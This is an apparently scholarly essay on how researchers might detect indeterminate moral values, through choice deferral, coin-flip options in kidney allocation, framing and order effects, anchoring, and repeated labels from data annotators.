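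About 35% of the people who could defer did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half the menus. In the first experiment, participants could try on the headsets before the final choice, while in the second they received no new information. Deferral was about as common in both, which suggests that many people weren't deferring only to get information. But deferring cost less in the second experiment, which may have made up for the missing information.

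The researchers then compared how consistently the two groups chose. Someone who picks one headset when another is available should not pick the second from a menu that also includes the first. Across both experiments, 71% of those who could defer never violated this rule, compared with 57% of those who couldn't. However, people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. About 10% of random choosers would pass the same test in the first group, and almost none would in the second. Subtracting these shares leaves 61% and 57%, which reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to 4.

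Better evidence comes from a questionnaire about indecisiveness in everyday life. Among the most indecisive third of participants, 78% were fully consistent when they could defer and 47% when they couldn't. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. This fits the idea that forced choices produce contradictions mainly in people who find it hard to choose. However, a separate experiment with lotteries found no significant overall difference in consistency between people who could defer and those who couldn't.

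Some people clearly deferred for other reasons. The first experiment included menus with only one headset, where deferring risked £1 and there was nothing to decide. The researchers excluded 58 people who deferred on at least one of these menus, leaving 86 in that group. Their main results also held without this exclusion. But when so many people risk money to put off a choice with one option, a deferral by itself is poor evidence of an unresolved conflict. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

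### Flipping a coin for a kidney

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to moral choices about who should receive a kidney. Participants saw 15 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. One group of 60 had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

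If people chose the coin only when they saw the patients as equal, then splitting the coin answers evenly between the two patients should reproduce the forced choices. In the forced group, the more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, splitting the coin answers gives 77%, and discarding them gives 89%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods. If the groups were otherwise alike, people who chose the coin would have had to pick the more popular patient about 71% of the time under forced choice. Many of them must have favored one patient and still preferred to leave the decision to chance.

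In one example, two patients are identical except that A has three drinks a week and B has four. Participants overwhelmingly chose A when they had to pick a patient, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. This pair resembles the control question in the sweetening test, since one patient is a slightly changed version of the other. People noticed the difference and agreed that it favored A, so their values hardly left the comparison indeterminate. They may have thought that one drink a week was too small a reason to deny someone a kidney. If so, choosing the coin expressed a definite judgment that a fair lottery was the best option. McElfresh and colleagues also suggest that some participants wanted to avoid a difficult decision or the responsibility for it.

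To study such reasons, the researchers wrote five models of when a person flips the coin. Each model gives every patient a total score, u, and sets a threshold, λ.

| Reason for flipping the coin | Participants for whom the model fitted best |
|---|---|
| The scores are close | 29 |
| The scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both scores are low | 8 |
| Both scores are high | 22 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

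In the first model, choosing A has a strength of u(A) − u(B), choosing B has a strength of u(B) − u(A), and flipping the coin has a strength of λ. The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its strength. With a threshold of λ = 1, a person flips the coin 57% of the time when u(A) and u(B) differ by 0.2, but only 12% of the time when they differ by 3. The other models use different formulas for the strengths.

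McElfresh and colleagues fitted the models to 106 people who had each judged 40 pairs and had chosen the coin at least once. A small neural network fitted best for 30 people, and two other simple models fitted best for six. No single reason explained most people's coin flips. The network fitted the answers it was trained on far better than new ones, so its success partly reflects overfitting. The differences among the simpler models are also uncertain, because there were only 20 training answers per person.

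The last model in the table comes closest to value indeterminacy, and it was never the best fit. With a threshold of zero, it describes someone who permits every weighting of the features, so even an enormous advantage on one feature can't outweigh a slight disadvantage on another. That is far more permissive than allowing only weights from 0.4 to 0.6. None of the five models describes a person with a limited range of weights, who flips the coin only when the ranking changes within that range. The poor fit shows that few people treat every conflict between features as unresolvable, but it is weak evidence about narrower ranges.

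*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) offered the coin to language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rarely took it, unlike human participants. The study then replaced the coin with one of four statements: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. The models still seldom opted out, though the wording affected how often some of them did. The same four statements would be useful with people, because someone who wants more information has a different problem from someone who thinks both patients deserve the kidney.

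After training on 30 answers from each of 132 people, four smaller models chose to flip a coin much more often, but over 60% of their coin flips came on questions where the person had chosen a patient. The models also missed over 75% of the people's own coin flips. Some of these mismatches may have been unavoidable, because the people might have answered differently if asked again.

### Borderline cases of ordinary words

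If Broome is right that "better than" is vague, people should respond to hard moral comparisons somewhat as they respond to borderline cases of other words. In *Natural Categories: Well Defined or Fuzzy Sets?* (1978), the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether items belonged to a category, such as whether an olive is a fruit, and repeated the questions in a later session. People disagreed with each other most about items that were neither typical members nor clear non-members, and they reversed about 22% of their own judgments on these items. They were much more consistent about clear cases.

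The pattern resembles the contrast between controversial and uncontroversial kidney pairs, and it is ambiguous in the same way. On the epistemic view, "fruit" has an exact boundary that nobody knows, and people waver because they are guessing which side an olive falls on.

Later experiments asked people to describe borderline cases instead of just sorting them. In *Contradictions at the Borders* (2011), the philosopher David Ripley showed people pairs of a circle and a square, with the two shapes a different distance apart in each pair. He asked how strongly they agreed with sentences such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square". They agreed most when the distance was intermediate. Agreement with sentences of the form "neither is nor isn't" showed a similar rise at intermediate distances.

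In *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), Sam Alxatib and Francis Jeffry Pelletier showed participants drawings of five men of different heights. A little under half of participants accepted that the man of middling height was "tall and not tall", and a little over half accepted that he was "neither tall nor not tall". Participants could also answer that they couldn't tell. Someone who thinks "tall" has an exact but unknown boundary should prefer that answer, because on that view the man is either tall or not tall, so neither description can be true.

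These answers have rival explanations too. "He is and he isn't" may be a casual way of saying that someone is fairly tall, or tall by one standard and not by another. A person who says it may not believe that the question lacks an answer.

### Carrying the methods over to moral cases

That ambiguity is worse with moral comparisons. If patient A would benefit more from a kidney but patient B has waited longer, most people would accept that A is both better and not better than B as a candidate. They could accept this and still be certain that A should receive the kidney. The question therefore has to be about the overall choice, for instance whether giving the kidney to A would be "better, all things considered".

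"Neither" causes a different problem, because people could choose it whether they think two patients tie exactly or are on a par. Researchers need to ask about equality separately, and to offer an answer such as "one is better, but I can't tell which" for people who think there is a hidden answer. People who have never thought about these distinctions may still choose among the answers arbitrarily, so researchers should repeat these questions as well.

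With height or distance, experimenters can also arrange the cases along a measured scale before asking for judgments. Moral cases rarely come with such a scale, but numbers of people can supply one. For example, a participant might choose between rescuing one 20-year-old and rescuing some number of 70-year-olds. If she thinks one 20-year-old counts for exactly four 70-year-olds, there is a tie only at four. If her values permit any rate from 2.5 to 6.5, the comparison is indeterminate at three, four, five and six. As with the urns, the researcher can present the whole series and count how often she declines to choose. An exact tie can explain at most one refusal in the series.

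As the drinking example shows, such a series needs a control pair in which one option is slightly but clearly better. For a participant who thinks that age matters, the choice could be between rescuing a 20-year-old and rescuing an otherwise identical 21-year-old. If she still wants to flip a coin, she probably regards a lottery as fair when the difference is small, and her refusals to choose elsewhere may have the same explanation. Offering a delay instead of a coin removes the lottery's appeal as a fair procedure, but she may then postpone because she hopes to learn more. Using both alternatives at least makes it harder for one rival explanation to account for all her answers. If she declines to choose at several steps whether the alternative is a coin or a delay, chooses firmly in the control, and says that no further fact would help her, then a near-tie is a poor explanation of her answers.

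Paying participants for accurate answers is harder when the choices are imaginary. In the urn and headset experiments, people received what they chose, so a careless answer could leave them with the option they wanted less. A volunteer who judges imaginary patients loses nothing by choosing the coin to finish sooner. Charging her a small fee for choosing the coin would discourage this, but someone who badly wants to avoid deciding who lives might pay it even if she knows whom she would choose.

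## Changing the wording, the order and the time to reflect

Besides giving people new ways to answer, such as a coin flip or a delay, a researcher can keep the answer options the same and change the question. If a change in wording or order changes someone's answer while the described facts stay the same, that is a framing effect. People whose values leave a case open might be especially easy to sway like this. But the researcher first has to allow for the noise floor, the reversals that occur even when the question doesn't change.

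### Measuring wording effects against a noise floor

Suppose the power is failing on a computer that runs five copied minds. An engineer can keep it running by diverting power from a second computer, which runs one mind. The researcher asks 400 people whether the engineer should do this. One wording of the question ends with "which will save five minds", and the other ends with "which will destroy one mind". In both versions, the story before the question gives both facts.

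Every participant answers twice, a week apart. Half see the same wording both times, and 12% of them reverse their answer. The other half see a different wording the second time, and 20% of them reverse. The change in wording therefore accounts for about 8 of those 20 percentage points.

The true-and-error model gives a slightly higher figure for the share of people whose underlying answer depends on the wording. If f is that share, and those people give different answers 88% of the time:

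0.20 = 0.12(1 − f) + 0.88f

This gives f = 0.08/0.76, or about 10.5%.

With 200 people in each half, the excess of 8 points has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a study of this size can only just detect such an effect. One wording may also be harder to follow and so produce more slips. Among the people who see the same wording twice, half should therefore see the first wording and half the second, so that the noise floor reflects both.

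### Why comparing two groups doesn't count the people who switch

Most framing experiments show each wording to a different group of people. Suppose that, out of every 100 people who see both wordings, 15 approve of diverting the power only when the question mentions the five minds, and 5 approve only when it mentions the one. Twenty people have switched, but approval differs by only 10 points between the wordings. An experiment with separate groups would show only the 10-point difference. If 10 people had switched in each direction, it would show no effect.

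The best-known framing experiment has the same limitation. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. The other version described the same outcomes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72% chose the first programme when the description mentioned lives saved, but only 22% did when it mentioned deaths.

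The gap of 50 points means that at least half of the participants would have given different answers to the two versions. The figure could be as high as 94%, if all 72% who chose the certain programme in the first version would have rejected it in the second, and all 22% who chose it in the second would have rejected it in the first. Some of this switching might have nothing to do with the wording. If everyone had a 72% chance of choosing the certain programme in the first version and a 22% chance in the second, 62% would switch between versions, but 40% would also switch if they saw the first version twice.

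Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, used the gap between groups to estimate how many judgments depend on the frame. She was answering the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. In the experiments she reviewed, the statistically significant gaps ranged from 4 to 40 percentage points and averaged about 20. She concluded that about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same in the other frame, and that this might make moral intuitions reliable enough.

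McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between groups does not measure the probability that a given person's judgment depends on the frame. Demaree-Cotton's method gives only the minimum share of people whose judgment does, because it assumes that nobody's judgment shifted against the general trend. But her average leaves out comparisons in which researchers found no significant effect, so it may exaggerate the usual difference between groups.

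Demaree-Cotton herself points out that an average of 20% could mean either that everyone's judgments depend on the frame a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time and the rest never are. To find out which, researchers have to give the same people several framed questions.

### How large the effects are

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that compared separate groups, describing outcomes as gains or losses shifted moral judgments by an average of half a standard deviation, enough to move an evenly split group to about 69% in favour of one option. They also found signs of publication bias, including a cluster of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. After they corrected for this, the average effect fell to 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an evenly split group to about 59%.

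The effect also varies between cases. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that people's answers to moral dilemmas depended strongly on whether the wording mentioned killing or saving. The order of the questions mattered in one series, in which all the dilemmas were of the same kind, but had no major effect in two others. The groups in the study of order had only 29 or 30 people each, according to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such experiments. The review finds some publication bias in research on order but still treats the effect as real. By contrast, *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports no significant effect of framing on the choices of 1,040 participants who judged a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death.

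Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect within the same people. They argue that experiments with separate groups can't measure the extent of framing effects accurately, and conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Testing the same people lets researchers count how many switch, but some may switch even when the wording stays the same. When the same pair later retested sacrificial dilemmas, they found a reversal rate of 14%. Researchers who study wording this way would need to find a higher rate before they could attribute the reversals to wording.

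### Order effects among philosophers

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether training protects people from these effects by comparing 324 philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. The order of the cases influenced the philosophers about as much as everyone else. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they tried to reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

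Participants rated actions from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. Participants also saw a case in which someone saves the five by pushing a person in front of the boxcar, or by dropping the person through a trapdoor. Switch had an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of the push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2.

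This difference suggests that people wanted to judge the two cases alike and adjusted the judgment they held less firmly. The share who gave both cases the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when the push came first. Comparing how far the ratings of two cases shift may therefore show which case people are less sure about, but it doesn't show whether their values determine an answer to that case.

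Schwitzgebel and Cushman also repeated the disease problem with slightly different numbers. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these topics, or said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected by order.

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each question appeared. Their instructions were to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases as the others, and fewer of them rated the two cases the same (39% compared with 54%). So reflection changed some answers, but it didn't reduce the effects of wording or order.

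Evidence that order also changes people's principles is weaker. One such principle is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the side-effect cases first, compared with 46% of those who saw them second. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%, and the difference was not significant.

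### Bias, information or an open question

Someone whose answer changes with the wording may still have a fixed answer that one of the wordings pushed her away from. Suppose the kidney volunteer's values give benefit a weight of exactly 0.45, so she should choose patient B. A description that begins with how much each patient would benefit might lead her to use a weight of 0.55 and choose A, a mistake by her own standards.

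She may instead have taken different information from each wording. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On this reading, the certain programme in the disease problem may save more than 200 people in the first version and fewer than 200 in the second. The gamble saves 200 on average in both, so it makes sense to choose differently.

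Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Each of their participants judged two disasters, one described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. Answers about the second disaster moved towards those that people typically gave to the opposite wording when it came first. If the effect came only from information in the wording, it should have been the same in both positions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also think that experts on framing would have known the numbers were meant to be exact. Still, people may have both drawn information from the wording and tried to be consistent with their first answer. Stating in both versions that exactly 200 people will live and exactly 400 will die would test Mandel's explanation more directly.

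A third possibility is that the volunteer's values left the question open and the wording determined her answer. If her values permit any weight on benefit from 0.4 to 0.6, a description that begins with benefit might lead her to use 0.55, and one that begins with waiting might lead her to use 0.45. She would give the same two answers as someone with a biased judgment, but her values permit both.

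Many framing experiments draw attention to one of two conflicting considerations. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes an experiment in which a man can save five swimmers by making a noise that diverts a shark towards a fisherman. Depending on the version, participants read at the end of the question that the noise will save the swimmers or that it will kill the fisherman. Someone whose values don't rank these considerations might go with whichever one she has just read about. Someone with a fixed answer might do the same because she briefly neglects the other consideration.

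Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, questions whether framing effects involve instability. He contrasts them with priming effects, in which incidental features of the surroundings, such as a dirty desk, supposedly alter moral judgments. Priming experiments in social psychology have repeatedly failed to replicate, while framing research still looks solid. On his account, someone can have a stable intuition that the certain programme is right in the first version of the disease problem, another that the gamble is right in the second, and a third that the right answer can't differ between them. He says he has all three at once.

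If Knobe is right, a person might reverse her judgment every time the wording changes but never when it stays the same. Repeating a single wording would then make her values look completely settled. The researcher has to confront her with the conflict between her judgments, and see which intuition she gives up, if any, to find out whether her values are settled.

### Showing both wordings together

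In the case of the copied minds, the researcher can first ask each person one randomly chosen version of the question. Later she shows them both versions side by side, explains that they describe the same outcome, gives them as long as they want to think, and asks for one answer and a reason. After a week she asks again, using a single wording.

Suppose the wordings have a larger effect than before, so that 70% of people who see "save" first approve of diverting the power, but only 40% of those who see "destroy" first do. The side-by-side stage might then produce either of these results.

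| Share who approve | Saw "save" first | Saw "destroy" first |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 70% | 40% |
| Side by side, if the groups converge | 57% | 56% |
| Side by side, if they stay apart | 68% | 43% |

If the groups converge, people may have corrected a bias caused by the first wording, or the fuller description may have cleared up a misunderstanding. To tell which, the researcher can give another group both facts in the question from the start. If the wording makes no difference in that group, missing or misread information is the more likely explanation.

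Similar percentages don't show that individuals have settled on firm answers, since 57 per cent of each group might approve even if many people are still wavering. The researcher has to check whether the same people give the same answer a week later under either wording, and whether changing the wording still produces reversals above the noise floor. Agreement also looks less accidental if people approve for a reason they accept in similar cases, such as that the engineer should save as many minds as possible.

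If the groups stay apart, each person's answer still depends on which wording she saw first. This would happen if the first wording settled an open question, but it would also happen if people defended their first answer to look consistent. To reduce that pressure, the researcher can show a new group both versions before asking for any answer. If people in that group often reverse their answers when they see the same page again, and say that no further fact would help, it becomes more plausible that the question is open. On the epistemic view, they could still be failing to find a hidden answer.

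Convergence can also mislead, because showing two things together may change how people judge them. In six studies with 719 participants, *Moral preference reversals* compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the actions separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them together. Seeing the two actions together may help people notice the difference in lives saved, or make them give it too much weight. So the answer people give when they see everything at once doesn't necessarily fit their values.

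Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran only part of this test in their reflection condition. They asked people to imagine other descriptions but did not show them the same disaster in both wordings. Fifteen seconds is also a short time to work out a moral view, and they did not question participants again later. Their results show that a brief pause doesn't remove framing effects, but people might converge if they had longer to think or could discuss the case.

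### Seeing how other people judged

Other people's verdicts can prompt someone to reconsider without giving her any new facts about the case. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and others say who was at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, some saw how certain each side was, some saw both, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged the same dilemma again.

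The study counts a judgment as "weakened" if the person changed her verdict or became less confident in it. This happened to 5.3% of judgments in the control group and 15.9% when people saw how divided Reddit users were. With the control group as a baseline, the information accounts for an increase of about 10.6 percentage points. These figures are not reversal rates, because many people may have kept their verdict and only lost some confidence. The control group answered twice within minutes, when people could easily remember their first answer.

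Among participants who saw only the division of opinion, 27.3% of judgments weakened when most Reddit users disagreed with the participant, compared with 7.9% when most agreed. The information also made some people more confident. Among judgments that started below full confidence, 25.9% strengthened without a change of verdict, compared with 8.6% in the control group. Seeing how certain each side was had a smaller effect on weakening (10.6% of judgments weakened), and 12.1% weakened when participants saw both kinds of information.

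People in the minority tended to lose confidence and people in the majority tended to gain it, which could bring a group closer to agreement. But participants saw no arguments, so these changes don't show that the majority had better reasons. Someone who moves towards the majority may think others have noticed something she missed, or may just dislike being in the minority. Learning that a case divides people may also reasonably make her less confident, even if she still thinks it has an answer.

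Chen and colleagues measured only immediate responses and note that the changes may not last. A follow-up could question people again after a few weeks. It could also show different participants real groups with opposite majorities. If people moved towards whichever majority they saw, their agreement would be better evidence of social influence than of what their values already implied.

### Preferences that people make while answering

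Even a lasting answer may not have existed before the question was asked. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff contrasts two views of what people bring to a survey. On the first view, people already have values on most specific questions, and the researcher only has to ask properly. On the second, they have firm values only on basic or familiar matters and work out the rest when asked. If the second view is right, better wording can help people think, but even neutral wording can't uncover an answer they haven't formed.

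Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) similarly argues that people form their preferences partly in response to how they are asked. It draws on experiments in which different ways of asking produced opposite rankings. For example, people often choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but set a higher price on the second, because they focus on the chance of winning when choosing and on the amount when setting a price. This can happen even when a person has firm general values, such as wanting more money and less risk, if those values don't settle how much risk to accept for more money.

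Constructed answers can also look orderly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the upper half offered 57 to 107% more, depending on the product, than those with numbers in the lower half. Yet nearly all the students priced related products in a sensible order, offering more for the better of two wines and more for a keyboard than for a trackball.

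The size of this effect is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak anchoring effects for ordinary goods in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012).

*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) describes something similar in moral choices. In its first experiment, 130 participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Pictures of dice represented the groups, with figures of people inside the dots. The groups always had the same number of people but different numbers of dots. Feedback taught some participants that it was "correct" to save the group with fewer dots, and taught others the opposite. Participants kept applying the rule after the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, when the rule conflicted with saving more people, participants tended to save more people.

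So an arbitrary rule guided choices only when the number of lives was equal. But the first experiment doesn't show that the participants' values were indeterminate. The participants may have regarded the two groups as exactly equal, in which case following any rule would have been consistent with their values. They may also have kept using the rule because the experimenters had called it correct.

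Researchers could test moral trade-offs for coherent arbitrariness by giving different people different starting numbers. Suppose half the participants first say whether it is better to spare one person a month of back pain or 10 people a one-day migraine. The other half answer the same question with 200 migraine sufferers instead of 10. Everyone then says how many migraines would be as bad as the month of pain. The answers average 30 in the first group and 90 in the second. When the researchers ask about two months of pain, people in both groups double their number.

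Each person now looks consistent, and a retest a week later might confirm it. Only the comparison between groups shows that the first question influenced the exchange rate. Participants' values may still set limits on that rate. If nearly everyone thinks that two migraines are less bad than the month of pain and 10,000 are worse, whichever number they saw first, their values probably settle those comparisons. The starting number may have filled a gap that their values leave somewhere between these limits, or it may have biased their guesses about an exact rate that their values already fix.

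## Disagreement among annotators

People who label data for AI systems often disagree even when they read the same wording. Usually a few annotators each label an item once, so that the budget covers as many items as possible. This makes sense if every item has a correct label and annotators miss it only by mistake, because the others can outvote whoever is wrong. But a single answer from each person doesn't show who would give the same answer again.

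Suppose two annotators judge the same two-option moral cases and disagree on 30% of them. Very different pairs of annotators could have that same rate of disagreement.

| What the annotators are like | Disagreement between the two | Reversals by each |
|---|---|---|
| They have firm answers, which differ on 30% of cases | 30% | 0% |
| Their underlying answers always match, but each errs about 18% of the time | 30% | 30% |
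| They toss coins on 60% of cases and firmly agree on the rest | 30% | 30% |

Most datasets contain only the information in the middle column. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported self-agreement, meaning how often annotators give an item the same label when they see it again. Authors who explained why they repeated items usually wanted to check annotation quality. None suggested that inconsistency might be informative about the items themselves.

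### Asking several people more than once

A better design has the same people label the same cases at least twice. For the price of having 40 people label 100 cases once, a researcher can have 20 people label them twice, two weeks apart. She can then compare each person's answers with their own earlier answers and with everyone else's.

Suppose two people disagree on 30% of the cases, and each reverses on 20% when asked again. The true-and-error formula works here with two people in place of two sessions. If d is the share of cases on which their underlying answers differ, and errors are independent and equally common on every case:

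0.30 = 0.20(1 − d) + 0.80d = 0.20 + 0.6d

This gives d = 0.10/0.60, or one case in six. Of the 30 points of disagreement, 20 would arise even if the annotators' underlying answers always matched.

The estimate depends heavily on where the errors fall. Suppose people never reverse on half of the cases and reverse 40% of the time on the other half, which still averages 20%. If their underlying answers differ only on the error-free cases, they differ on 10% of all cases. If they differ only on the error-prone cases, they have to differ on all of them, or 50% of the total, because errors often make two people with different views give the same answer. Researchers should therefore estimate both rates separately for easy and hard cases.

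The gap between the two rates can be interpreted without assuming equal errors. Suppose one person chooses A with probability p, the other chooses it with probability q, and all their answers are independent. They disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which exceeds the average of their reversal rates by (p − q)². The 10-point gap in the example is the average of this squared difference over all cases.

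Suppose two people's values leave a case open, and each person labels it several times. If both toss a coin, they disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with their own earlier labels, so the gap between the two rates is zero. If one chooses A 70% of the time and the other 30%, they disagree with each other 58% of the time and with themselves 42% of the time, a gap of 16 points. They then look like two error-prone people with opposite views, although neither has a settled view. Repeated labels therefore separate differences between people from variation within each person, but they don't show what causes that variation.

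### How often annotators agree with themselves

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) analysed labels from 22 people who judged twice, at least two weeks apart, whether each of 96 texts was hateful. On average, people repeated their own label 74.5% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 64.2% of the time. The formula implies that two people's underlying labels differed on about a fifth of the texts. If their underlying labels had all matched, reversals would still have produced about 70% of the observed disagreement.

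Half of the texts switched between English and German in the second round. People were slightly more consistent on those texts, so translation doesn't explain the reversals. But the assumption that everyone makes errors at the same rate clearly fails, since the most consistent person repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent only 20%. Someone answering at random would repeat about half, so the least consistent person may have changed standards between rounds or confused the options.

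*Consistency is Key* reports similar figures for 16 people who repeated four labelling tasks after two weeks. They repeated their own labels 74.2% of the time and matched each other 66.7% of the time. For the two tasks with only two options, the formula implies that people's underlying labels differed on about one text in eight when they judged offensiveness, and one in fourteen when they judged whether a word referred to something. These figures can't represent ordinary text, because the researchers picked items on which earlier annotators had often disagreed.

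Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed inferring the cause of disagreement from the two kinds of agreement. If annotators each answer consistently but disagree with one another, the item is probably subjective. If they are also inconsistent, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators may have been careless. To test the scheme, two experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their categories were not significantly related to the agreement rates, and the experts often disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Even if the scheme had worked, it would have grouped open questions of value with badly worded items.

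Newer studies find very different degrees of stability. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of language-model responses on five-point scales. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Correlations between different people's ratings were 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning. Together, these results suggest that people interpreted meaning in different but stable ways. However, a small average change is weaker evidence of stability if most ratings fall near the same point on the scale.

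In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, from five weeks to ten months apart. The kappa for the labels between rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29, although the expert had devised the categories. The boundaries between segments were more stable (0.47 to 0.73), so general carelessness probably doesn't explain the unstable labels.

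In two of the myths, the expert often assigned much the same sequence of roles but started each role a step earlier or later. Because these shifts aren't independent errors, a simple error model would miss how much the readings had in common. One person's readings of myths can't show how stable moral labels are. But if a person can have a kappa of 0.2 with her own earlier labels, a kappa of 0.2 between two people doesn't necessarily mean their views differ.

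### Separating errors from valid alternatives

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the different views can't all be right. Her term covers more than indeterminacy, since it also includes firm differences of opinion, ambiguous wording and questions with several correct answers.

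Much of the early evidence came from natural language inference, in which people judge whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate each pair of sentences on a sliding scale. Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If people disagreed only because of random error, the ratings for each pair should cluster around a single peak. To test this, they set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted two models to the rest, one with a single peak and one that allowed several, and checked which better predicted the ten.

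The two models did equally well on most pairs. Where they differed, the model with several peaks nearly always did better, and the disagreements persisted as the researchers collected more ratings. Plank cites this study as finding plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Two peaks could come from two groups of people who firmly hold different interpretations, or from one group whose members switch between interpretations. Adding raters makes the peaks clearer but doesn't show which explanation is right.

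*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let people choose several labels for the same premise-hypothesis pair. They chose only one in 83% of their responses, and the paper presents this as evidence that much of the variation is between individuals. That is reasonable evidence against conscious uncertainty, but the same person can confidently choose one label and then a different one on another day.

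In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to reconsider their own answers. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense, without being told who had written it. They endorsed 88.6% of their own. The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still endorses their own explanation for it.

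Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels whose original annotators still endorsed them, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other annotators endorsed. Some variation remained even then, with the average pair having 1.28 different labels, down from 1.76. The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, because removing labels that other people reject also removes disagreement.

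One item shows how hard it is to identify an error. Its first sentence is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and its second is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text mentioned cents, not dollars. The annotator later rejected that explanation, but two other annotators accepted it. Under the researchers' rule, the label is an error, but the annotator may have changed their mind after reading the other explanations.

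Judging whether an explanation makes sense is also different from choosing an answer. The kidney volunteer could find "A would benefit more" and "B has waited longer" equally sensible reasons and still firmly prefer B. A version of this method for moral cases should ask people to judge the reasons and then choose again.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, developed a statistical model that divides the variation in labels into four parts: the difficulty of the item, each annotator's general tendency (such as strictness), momentary noise, and a stable difference in how a particular person interprets a particular item. They tested the model on the VariErr data.

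When Chew and colleagues treated the consensus label as correct, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. When they treated each annotator's later judgment of their own label as correct, ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of an error. Annotators disagreed with each other more about these items but were more likely to stand by their own labels. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single shared truth. However, they had identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of labels, so the first result partly follows from how they chose the items.

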